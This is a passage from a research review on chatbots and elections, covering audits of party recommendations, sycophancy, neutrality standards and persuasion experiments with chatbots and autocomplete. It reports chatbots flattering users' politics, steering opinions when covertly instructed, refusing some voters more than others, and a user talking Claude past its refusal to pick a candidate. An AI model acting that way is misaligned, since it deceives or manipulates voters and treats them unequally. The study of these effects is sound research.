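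An outside evaluation gives a much worse impression. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and found that 90 percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. An answer could fail by citing a weak source without favouring anyone, so the 90 percent figure does not measure slant.

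### What happens when voters ask for a party

The most detailed audit of voting advice comes from Japan. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested five models during the last week of the campaign for the Lower House election on February 8, 2026: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which also searched posts on X. Each prompt described an invented voter and asked the model to search the web and choose one of eleven parties.

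The experiment was factorial: the researchers used every combination of two genders, two types of area, eleven regions and 25 policy conditions, which produced 1,100 prompts per model per day. Twenty-four of the policy conditions gave a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on one of twelve issues, and the last gave none. Four models ran for seven days and one for five, for a total of 36,300 prompts. Because each opinion appeared equally often with every gender, area type and region, the researchers could isolate its effect.

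Voters' opinions shifted the recommendations much more than demographic details, which shifted them by 0.5 to 7 percentage points. When a voter supported amending the constitution, the models were 50 to 68 points more likely to recommend the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the prime minister's conservative party. When a voter opposed the amendment, they were 37 to 98 points more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. Two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held equally left-leaning positions on this and several other issues, but the models rarely converged on them. Four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern in March.

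When voters gave no opinion, the models had no general bias to the left. Three of the five recommended the LDP in 41 to 50 percent of cases, and the other two refused to choose more than half the time. When voters did give opinions, GPT-5 Mini refused those with right-leaning opinions more often (21 percent) than those with left-leaning ones (16 percent). Among voters with right-leaning views on foreign workers, it refused 38 percent.

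Miyazaki and Hall attribute the Communist Party's advantage to its website, which is fully open to chatbots and includes a party newspaper that models often label as independent news. Major Japanese newspapers block the programs that collect web pages for AI. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were the main source for 42 percent of GPT-5 Mini's answers. The explanation is plausible, but Miyazaki and Hall did not test a model that could search everything except the party's site. If they are right, a party could gain recommendations just by changing its website.

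A Spanish audit points to a similar cause. Researchers at the Open University of Catalonia asked popular chatbots more than 1,200 questions, such as whom to vote for if worried about unemployment. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* reports that every platform recommended the governing centre-left PSOE most often, and attributes this to the question-and-answer pages and tables on the party's websites. Being in government may also have helped the PSOE, because governing parties attract more coverage.

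Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 29, 2025, the country's data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok against two established voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. In more than 56 percent of cases, the chatbots put either the PVV, the far-right party of Geert Wilders, or GroenLinks-PvdA, a left-wing alliance, first, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). For one chatbot the share was over 80 percent. The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats (CDA) or several smaller parties first, even when the user's views exactly matched theirs.

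The Dutch watchdog called the result "highly distorted and polarised", according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). A single left-right score could miss this problem. If a chatbot sent equal numbers of centrist voters to the far right and the left, its average lean would be zero, but the centre parties would lose votes.

These audits tested direct requests for a party recommendation, which are rare, so they reveal little about the ordinary explanations that make up most political use of chatbots.

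### How answers change with the user's politics

A chatbot's average lean can hide large differences between the answers it gives to different people. *Framing the Narrative* varied the details models were given about a user and measured how much of the variation in their answers each detail explained, after setting aside the effects of the others. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, a stated political preference explained 12 to 37 percent of the variation. No other characteristic explained more than 2 percent.

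Chatbots may adjust their answers on political tests to suit whoever seems to be asking, as survey researchers have long known people do with interviewers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) ran three standard political tests on six models under different conditions, collecting 30,990 responses. Telling the models that the questioner was a conservative Republican shifted their answers substantially. If models answer political questionnaires as though a left-leaning academic were asking, part of their measured slant is sycophancy, and a conservative user would see less of that slant.

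The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* describes how Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, sent Claude a photograph of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. Claude declined, but after she asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, it advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* also found that users could easily get around the political safeguards of most of the seven chatbots it tested, except Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.

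A chatbot can adapt to a user without being sycophantic. A voter who wants lower taxes and asks which party agrees should get a different answer from one who wants higher taxes. The chatbot becomes sycophantic if it also tells each of them that the evidence supports their view. The large shifts in the Japanese experiment were mostly legitimate adaptation, and the problem was which left-wing party the models chose.

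A chatbot can have a fixed slant, which pushes all users the same way, and also be sycophantic, which pushes them apart. Suppose half the electorate is left-wing and half is right-wing, and everyone's views follow the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot moves left-wing users 1.5 points to the left and right-wing users 0.5 points to the right, the gap between them widens by two points and the average shifts half a point to the left.

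How often this happens in normal use is uncertain, because many users reveal little about their politics. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying how election answers vary between users but said it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about systematic bias, according to Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

### The dispute over what neutral means

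Every measure of slant needs a neutral point, and people disagree about where it should be. President Trump signed an executive order requiring chatbots to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", but *AI's Political Architecture* points out that his administration has not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias.

One standard for chatbots' political answers is equal treatment, which Anthropic's paired prompts are based on. It works well when a dispute is mainly about values. Hall's example is the death penalty, where people can agree on the basic facts and still disagree about which values matter most. Equal treatment works less well when the evidence favours one side. A chatbot that gave equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism would mislead users, even though it treated both sides equally.

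Others think chatbots should follow the evidence and the experts, even if one party likes the answer less. The Decoder argues along these lines against the Post's test, noting that some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. Experts can estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but they have no special authority on whether the higher pay is worth the lost jobs. Appealing to human rights is also harder to defend as neutral than appealing to science, since many political disputes are about what those rights include.

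A third standard is the midpoint of public opinion. By this standard, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were slanted when they argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. But the midpoint varies over time and between countries, so the same answer could be left-wing in Texas and ordinary in Denmark. Hall also warns that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo.

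An answer can meet one of the three standards and fail the other two. For example, a chatbot that says without qualification that human activity is warming the climate agrees with the experts, but it doesn't give both sides equal space, and in a country where many people have doubts, it goes further than the average voter.

Chatbots' own judgments can't settle which way their political answers lean. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that when models were told to answer as a centrist, their answers closely resembled their normal ones, even though their responses to individual statements placed them on the libertarian left. If a model misplaces the political centre, using that model to grade other models' answers could hide the slant the test is meant to find.

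### Why a slant score does not measure influence

A slant score describes an answer's text, but the same text can affect readers very differently. A left-leaning answer about taxes can't win over someone who already votes for the left, and a committed conservative may dismiss it. Readers who notice a slant may also discount it. Americans noticed a slant when Westwood and colleagues asked them to compare answers, but people reading a single answer have nothing to compare it with. In a British survey that XYZ describes, more than three-quarters of respondents considered information from AI neutral.

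The questions in these tests are also more contentious than most questions people ask. Suppose 80 percent of a chatbot's answers on disputed policies are one-sided, but only one in ten of its political answers concerns such a policy. If the rest are neutral explanations of things like how to register to vote, only 8 percent of its political answers would be one-sided.

The effect also depends on what the voter would have read otherwise. Yamil Velez, one of the researchers behind the stealth persuasion experiment, told The New York Times that "it is important to think about what is the alternative", since few voters will spend hours researching their ballot. A slightly slanted summary might replace a neutral voter guide, but it might also replace a party leaflet, which would leave the voter with more balanced information than the leaflet offered.

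## Experiments with chatbots given no side to argue

To test whether a chatbot's answers sway voters, researchers have people discuss politics with one, then compare their views with those of people who did something else. In the experiments below, nobody told the chatbot which side to take. The first prominent experiment found that three chatbots moved American voters towards Joe Biden. A later, larger experiment with newer models found no detectable shift.

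### Five exchanges about Biden and Trump

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) studied 935 registered US voters in May and June 2024, when Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic candidate. 695 of them discussed Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. The other 240 wrote down their thoughts on the candidates' policies. Before and after, everyone divided 100 points between the two candidates to show how far they leaned towards each.

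The best-known result is a 3.9-point increase in Biden's lead among the people who chatted. Beforehand, 317 leaned towards Biden, 312 leaned towards Trump and 66 were exactly neutral. Afterwards, the numbers were 333, 301 and 61. Biden's lead grew from 5 people to 32, or from 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the group.

The 3.9 points are the change in Biden's lead, which grows by two votes when one person switches directly from Trump to Biden. Biden's own share rose by 2.3 points. Only five people switched directly, while 16 moved from neutral to Biden and eight from Trump to neutral. The 3.9-point figure also compares people's answers only with their own earlier answers, not with the comparison group's, so it includes any change that came from spending time thinking about the candidates.

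Potter and colleagues compared the chatbot groups with the writing group on the 100-point scale, but not on votes. After adjusting for starting positions, participants who chatted leaned more towards Biden than those who wrote, by 1.5 points with Llama 3, 1.7 with Claude 3 and 2.3 with GPT-4. All three differences were statistically significant. Most participants were near one end of the scale or the other, and the group averages imply a standard deviation (SD) of at least 40 points, so the effects were at most about 0.04 to 0.06 SD.

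Even this comparison has a weakness, because the researchers recruited the two groups mostly on different days. Three hundred people chatted in mid-May, before a New York jury convicted Trump on May 30, while all the writers took part in June. Each person's change happened within one sitting, so the news can't have caused it directly, but it could have made one group more likely to change than the other. Dropout is less of a worry, because although seventeen people left during the chats and two during the writing, more people chatted, and the dropout rates were not significantly different statistically.

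A hidden system prompt told the models to lead the discussion and to include their own opinions of both candidates' policies in every reply. The prompt didn't assign them a side, so the lean towards Biden came from the models. But a default chatbot rarely volunteers an opinion on the candidates in every message, and some makers now instruct theirs not to. The experiment is best read as a test of what happens when a chatbot with a slant is required to express it.

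It is also unclear how much of the shift came from the models' slant. Llama 3 was the most pro-Biden of the three models in conversation, yet it moved Trump supporters least, from 6.8 to 7.6 points for Biden. GPT-4, the least pro-Biden, moved them from 8.2 to 11.5. Some Trump supporters complained that the AI sounded like a Democrat, and 15 of the 312 became more favourable to Trump. Among neutral participants, the order was reversed and Llama 3 had the largest effect, but only about 22 of them talked to each model.

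On the other hand, Biden supporters had as much room to move towards Trump as Trump supporters had to move towards Biden, but on average the Biden supporters did not move. That asymmetry is hard to explain if the models' lean made no difference.

Potter and colleagues measured the change immediately, and they acknowledge that it might have faded later or been smaller closer to the election. Kalla and Broockman's review of campaign contact gives reason to expect both.

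### A larger test finds no shift

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025; since revised) came closer to testing a default chatbot. The researchers asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported or opposed one proposal each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, they randomized whether the participant first discussed the proposal with a chatbot for three minutes. Some chatbots had instructions to argue for one side, while others were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

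The researchers had already given 43 models political questionnaires, and for each topic they picked models from the conservative and liberal ends of the results. If a model's slant influences people in ordinary conversation, those who talked to a conservative-leaning model should have ended up more conservative than those who talked to a liberal-leaning one. When the chatbots were given no side to argue, the effect was 0.2 percentage points in the opposite direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. Telling the chatbots to argue a side increased the effect by 10.6 points.

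The paper also reports that people moved 3.5 points towards the model's position on average. That average combines natural and instructed conversations, and the instructed ones account for the entire shift, so it does not estimate the effect of default chatbots.

The experiment makes a large effect from one short chat unlikely, but an effect of one percentage point would fit the data. Natural conversations had an odds ratio of 0.98, where 1 means no effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.17. In the paper's pooled result, an odds ratio of 1.48 corresponds to 3.5 percentage points. At the same rate, the top of the interval corresponds to about 1.4 points.

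This is an intention-to-treat estimate, and it includes 391 chats in which the participant typed nothing. Leaving those out barely changed the result.

A possible flaw is that a model's questionnaire answers may not predict how it talks. Only 50 percent of natural conversations ended on the side that the questionnaire predicted, compared with 60 percent when the chatbot was instructed to argue that side. If all the models gave mildly liberal answers in conversation, whatever their questionnaire scores, comparing the "conservative" models with the "liberal" ones would miss a leftward shift that they all produced.

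Such a shift should still have shown up in comparison with participants who had no chat or a deliberately balanced one, but it did not. The odds ratios for a conservative answer were 0.97 after talking to a conservative-leaning model and 0.99 after talking to a liberal-leaning one.

Part of the explanation may be that ordinary answers contain little slant. Aldahoul and colleagues gave five other models 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT. A panel of three AI judges classified 64 to 80 percent of each model's answers as neutral. Most of the rest leaned liberal.

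This null result and the shift towards Biden may not conflict. The team that found the shift asked its chatbots for opinions on two candidates and measured the change on a 100-point scale, which picks up small movements. The team that found no effect let its chatbots behave naturally and recorded only support or opposition, which changes only when someone switches sides. The models were also about two years apart. Neither team tested the request for opinions separately, so how much of the difference it explains is unknown.

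The two experiments also gave different results on who is easiest to move. In *Hidden Persuaders*, people who were more excited than concerned about AI moved 2.6 points towards Biden, compared with 1.0 point among people who did not trust it. Aldahoul and colleagues found no reliable difference by trust in chatbots, familiarity with them, interest in politics or breadth of news reading. In both experiments the researchers decided who would talk about politics, and people who raise the subject with a chatbot themselves may react differently.

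### Chatbots against internet search

The British government's AI Security Institute, which ran the survey of chatbot use in the 2024 election described above, also tested what people learn from chatbots. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in the UK to rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy on a seven-point scale. Participants then researched two of the four issues, chosen at random, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again.

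Researching an issue made participants believe true statements about it more and false ones less. Compared with issues they had not researched, the gap in belief between true and false statements widened by 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. It widened by only 0.02 more with chatbots than with search (95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search users.

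Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots inform people as well as search does, but the evidence is a little weaker than that sounds. They decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 0.05 in either direction as negligible, and they point out that their interval covers that range. But the usual test for equivalence requires the interval to fit inside that range, and theirs extends well beyond it. The data are also consistent with a difference between chatbots and search half as large as the effect of doing any research at all.

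The experiment also measured political views by asking people how much they agreed with statements such as "Immigration is a good thing for Britain overall". After researching an issue, people agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, a shift of 0.23 on the model's scale. The shift again differed by only 0.02 between people using chatbots and people using search engines, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.16.

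The chatbots moved people in a progressive direction but, as far as the data show, no more than an ordinary search did. The facts on these issues may have favoured progressive positions, or websites and chatbots may share a progressive lean. The sample may also have contributed, since 37 percent had voted to remain in the European Union and only 20 percent to leave, and people may look for material that suits their existing views.

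In a separate study of 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to flatter the user or to argue for a randomly chosen position. Neither instruction changed people's factual beliefs compared with GPT-4o given no such instruction. This result is compatible with the large effect of instructions in the American experiment, because here the persuasive chatbot could use only accurate information and the main outcome was factual belief rather than support for a policy.

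Search engines and chatbots have become more alike since these experiments. Most of the chatbots tested lacked the web search that current ones have, and search engines now put AI summaries above their links.

### How the comparison changes the question

Suppose support for a wealth tax is 50 percent among people who do nothing, 51 percent among people who chat with a chatbot about holidays, and 54 percent both among people who search for information about the tax and among people who ask a chatbot about it. The effect of asking a chatbot about the tax is then four percentage points compared with doing nothing, three compared with the holiday chat, and zero compared with searching.

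All three figures are correct. The first measures the whole effect of the conversation, including any effect of chatting with a machine. Comparing it with the placebo chat removes that part and leaves the effect of discussing the tax. The comparison with search measures the effect of using a chatbot instead of a search engine.

Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, compared ChatGPT with both Google and no outside help in experiments on US crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, but their gains were not substantively different from those of people who used Google. Whether chatbots appear to teach voters anything therefore depends on the comparison group.

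The right comparison for judging chatbots' effect on an election depends on what voters would have done otherwise. If chatbots mainly replace searches, the British results suggest little change in anyone's views. If chatbots are used by people who would otherwise have read nothing, the comparison with doing nothing is the better guide, and the progressive shift in the British experiment would count as unintended influence, even if every statement the voters read was true.

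### When changing someone's mind is a good thing

A voter may oppose a wealth tax because they think it applies to ordinary savings, then learn from a chatbot that it starts at $50 million and change their mind. Few people would call that manipulation, but a measure of chatbots' effect on an election has to include the changed vote. Whether that effect is a cause for concern is a separate question.

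In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tried to distinguish welcome from unwelcome influence by using deliberative polls as a standard. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then states its views again. The changes in the sample's views show roughly how public opinion might change if people had time to consider an issue properly.

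The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four US deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half the topics concerned how chatbots should behave. The others covered voting rules, climate and energy, and taxes and benefits. The researchers randomly assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest had a placebo chat about travel. The political conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

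About 44 percent of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved an average of 0.94 points on the US political proposals and 1.30 points on the proposals about AI.

These averages ignore direction, so opposite movements add up instead of cancelling out. They also include people who simply answered a little differently the second time. The 0.94 points therefore can't be used as the directional shift when estimating the effect on votes.

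To compare the chatbots with the polls, Hewitt and colleagues calculated the average change on each proposal, this time accounting for whether support rose or fell. Support tended to move in the same direction after the chatbot conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. The match was closer than chance would easily produce for both the political proposals and those about AI. There was no such match among people who chatted about travel, so discussing the relevant topic seems to have caused it.

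The chatbots did not reproduce all the effects of the polls. Deliberation narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on average, while the chatbot conversations left it practically unchanged. The overall spread of opinions narrowed after deliberation but widened by about 0.1 points after the chats, though not clearly more than in the travel group. The researchers suggest that sycophancy could be the reason, since a chatbot may agree with a user more readily than a stranger with opposing views would. They did not test this.

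The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less enjoyable and less compelling than most of the others. A voter's choice of chatbot may therefore affect their views less than one would expect from differences in slant scores.

Deliberative polls are a debatable standard. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing material, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can do this from a wholly neutral position. They also note that polls go out of date, which is why they left out immigration. A chatbot might sometimes inform people better than a poll did, they add, in which case the benchmark would count the improvement against the chatbot.

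A match in direction can also have more than one cause. If a deliberative poll increased support for solar power, a chatbot could match that result either by giving a fair account of the evidence or by favouring green policies. Reading the conversations could help show which had happened, because a fair account would include the costs of solar power and a slanted one might leave them out.

### Agreeable chatbots and firmer opinions

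The experiments on sycophancy measure a different outcome. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues measured extremity, which is how far a person's answer is from the middle of the scale. If a supporter of gun control moves from 80 to 83 out of 100 and an opponent moves from 20 to 17, both become three points more extreme, but their average support is still 50.

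*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments, the first of which involved 1,083 Americans and GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, and another with a chatbot instructed to question them. A third group discussed it with GPT-4o with no added instructions, and a placebo group talked about dogs and cats.

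Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the agreeable chatbot increased extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable one reduced extremity by 2.28. GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would. This result is the most relevant to unintended influence, and it means the finding in the study's title depends on telling the chatbot to agree.

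That could change from one model to the next, since makers adjust how agreeable their chatbots are. Hedrih mentions the recent rollback of a popular model amid concern about sycophancy. A default chatbot as agreeable as the instructed one might have similar effects.

A second experiment, with 1,019 people, extended the test to another model, GPT-5, and to the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, was designed to find the cause. Some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or challenged the user. The agreeable chatbots led to more extreme views than the disagreeable ones only when both supplied facts. Validation alone made the conversation more enjoyable but did not make opinions more extreme.

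This suggests that removing all the compliments from a chatbot could leave most of its political effect in place, because the effect comes mainly from which facts it selects. Users are also unlikely to notice this influence. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

Chatbots can also make people more certain about matters outside politics. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied personal disputes in two experiments with 1,604 people, which Iyer also describes. People who talked to a sycophantic model or read its responses became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

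Even when average opinion stays the same, greater certainty might make people more likely to vote or harder for a campaign to win over. The sycophancy experiments measured participants' attitudes and their opinions of the chatbot, so these effects remain possibilities.

### The experiments side by side

The table lists the main results. The effects are on different scales, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

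| Experiment | Design | Comparison | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potter and colleagues | 935 US voters; chatbots gave their own views on Biden and Trump | Writing about politics | Lean towards Biden, 0 to 100 | +1.5 to +2.3 points |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | 1,523 Americans; chatbots behaved naturally in one condition | Conservative-leaning models against liberal-leaning ones | Support for a policy | −0.2 percentage points towards the model's side; not distinguishable from zero |
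| Luettgau and colleagues | 1,147 people in the UK; standard chatbots | Internet search | Factual beliefs and political views | No detectable difference; both groups became better informed and more progressive |
| Taylor and Richey | Two US survey experiments with ChatGPT | Google or no outside help | Learning about crime rates and vaccine safety | More than with no help; similar to Google |
| Hewitt and colleagues | 4,088 Americans; six models as discussion partners | Chat about travel | Views on 65 proposals, 0 to 10 | Before-and-after change of 0.94 points (politics) and 1.30 (AI), ignoring direction |
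| Rathje and colleagues, default chatbot | GPT-4o without instructions | Chat about pets | Extremity | No significant increase |
| Rathje and colleagues, agreeable chatbot | Chatbot with instructions to validate the user | Chat about pets | Extremity and certainty | +2.68 and +4.04 percentage points |

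## Influence through summaries and writing help

Most people who bring a political subject to a chatbot want help with a task rather than a discussion. A voter might ask for a one-page summary of a long report on rent control, or for help writing to the city council about it. The summary has to leave out most of the report, and what it keeps may favour one side. If the chatbot suggests a sentence for the letter, the voter may accept it, send it under her own name and later think of it as her opinion.

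In most experiments on this kind of influence, researchers deliberately slanted the chatbot. The results show how a slanted chatbot can affect people's views, but measuring unintended influence directly requires testing a default chatbot.

### Four accounts of a strike and a protest

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 1,912 Americans. Participants read summaries of two events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read Wikipedia's account, GPT-4o's default account, or a GPT-4o account with a liberal or a conservative framing. They produced the framed versions by giving the model political opinions taken from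 survey data. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

After each summary, participants gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether school curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them.

| Summary | Source of the slant | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in SD |
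|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Comparison text | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | The model's own | 3.57 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | Added by researchers | 3.67 | +0.21 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | Added by researchers | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved readers to the left half as much as the deliberately liberal ones, although nobody had asked for a liberal framing. The researchers had told GPT-4o to write as a "historian and teacher", but its summaries still had a liberal framing without that instruction.

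The paper describes the effect as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one. That makes it sound larger than it is, because 3.47 and 3.57 are close together but fall on either side of 3.5. In standard deviations (SD), the effect is about four times the shift that Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks of covert steering, but people in this study answered straight after reading, on issues closely tied to the text. The estimate is also imprecise. If the four groups were equal in size, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.27 SD.

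When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any of them. Since there was a slight effect overall, the groups were probably too small for it to show. But a further statistical test gave moderate evidence of no effect in each group, which makes the overall result look fragile. The liberal summaries moved all three groups by 0.18 to 0.21 points, while the conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives.

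Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline, so the experiment can't show whether Wikipedia's account or GPT-4o's was fairer. Both events were left-wing movements, so a model that described every protest sympathetically would have looked liberal. The researchers found liberal framing in GPT-4o's summaries of other events, including anti-union protests, but they did not test how readers reacted to those summaries.

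*AI's hidden bias*, an AlphaGalileo press release on the study, quotes the view that the effects are "modest but could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. A study done in a single sitting can't show whether the effects compound.

AI summaries above search results may reach more voters than summaries people ask for. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested them on 2,004 people, using mock results pages on four publicly debated topics. People who saw an AI summary expressed attitudes and policy preferences closer to its position than people who saw a similar page without one. The researchers chose the positions, so the experiment shows that a few sentences above the links can influence the views people express, but it does not show that Google's summaries lean one way.

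### Suggestions that appear while people type

Research on how writing assistants affect opinions largely starts with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A randomly chosen third wrote without help. The others had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When they paused typing, it suggested a continuation, which they could accept word by word or ignore. The researchers deliberately slanted the assistant, using hidden instructions to make it favour social media for half of these people and criticise it for the other half.

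Later in the session, a survey asked participants whether social media was good for society. Thirty-five percent of those who had written unaided said it was, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant. On the full answer scale, the favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one moved it by 0.19 in the opposite direction. Simply having an assistant can't explain these shifts, because they went in opposite directions.

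Few participants noticed the slant. Ten percent of those who agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed. Only about 14 percent guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, so the rest were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

An autocomplete tool with no hidden instructions would probably follow the writer's lead, much as a sycophantic chatbot does. The researchers saw a similar tendency while building their assistants. At first they put a single hidden instruction before the participant's text, but when a participant argued strongly for the other side, GPT-3 stopped supporting its assigned position and continued the participant's argument. To prevent this, they had to insert another instruction just before the latest sentence. GPT-3 is several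 generations old, however, and newer models may keep to an assigned position more reliably.

### Contentious issues, and warnings that failed

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues later extended the method to more divisive subjects. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from an AI that the researchers had instructed to take a side, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes moved towards the AI's side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

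According to The Transmitter, most participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and neither warning them beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards made a difference. The failed debriefing is more surprising, because by then participants knew that the AI had been biased. Perhaps they had already adopted the arguments as their own, and learning where the arguments came from did not make them less convincing.

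A warning about bias may work better when people can see that somebody is trying to persuade them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that when ChatGPT was told to persuade people of academic economists' view in conversation, the impression that it was politically biased made it less persuasive. People who are told that an opponent is partisan can discount all of the opponent's arguments, but a warning that autocomplete may be biased still leaves writers to judge each suggestion, and most suggestions look reasonable.

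Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of writing experiments, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". But the experiments measured attitudes to issues rather than votes, and used a deliberately biased AI. Naaman called such a bias "a very plausible scenario" in a statement carried by Scientific American.

### What default writing assistants do to an opinion

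Writing assistants change how a political opinion comes across even when they aren't instructed to take a side. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political proposals. For each proposal, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or GPT-4o then produced another version from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The researchers told writers to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

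Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, when they read the AI-assisted versions. The models introduced this distortion, which made writers seem further towards whichever side they were already on. It therefore resembles the effect of sycophancy more than a lean towards one party.

The writers edited the AI's version only 23 percent of the time and preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases, even though most said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some saw a pop-up warning that AI tends to do this, but the warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it. Instructing the models to preserve the writer's position did not clearly help either.

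Röttger and colleagues studied how readers saw the writers, so their study doesn't show whether the writers' own opinions shifted to match the text. They did find an effect on readers' opinions. Among 7,996 people, AI-written paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further, out of 100, towards the paragraph's position than human-written ones did. A chatbot can therefore affect voters who have never used one, through the letters and posts of people who have, and surveys of chatbot use would miss these voters. This would favour one side only if that side used AI more or gained more from it. If supporters of a wealth tax drafted their letters with a chatbot and opponents wrote their own, the tax would gain a small advantage even if the model were perfectly neutral.

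### Partisan advice on a city budget

People also ask chatbots to comment on decisions they have already drafted. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such feedback on 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each participant played a mayor dividing leftover funds among public safety, schools, welfare and services for veterans. They submitted a draft budget, got feedback from a chatbot, exchanged at least three messages with it and then submitted a final version. The researchers again added the slant themselves, giving GPT-3.5 hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative, and a third version had no partisan instructions.

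The chatbots changed how people of the opposite party divided the budget. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut the schools' share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal one raised the schools' share by 5.0 points and cut the public safety share by 6.6. All four changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group. The changes were large for a short exchange, but no real money was at stake, and many people who have a firm view of a party's presidential candidate have none on how a city should divide a surplus.

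The same participants also used the chatbot to learn about two obscure issues, one that conservatives usually support and one that liberals usually support. One conservative issue was covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than a standard marriage. Democrats who talked to the conservative model became more supportive of the conservative issue than those who talked to the neutral model. Republicans who talked to the liberal model became less supportive of it.

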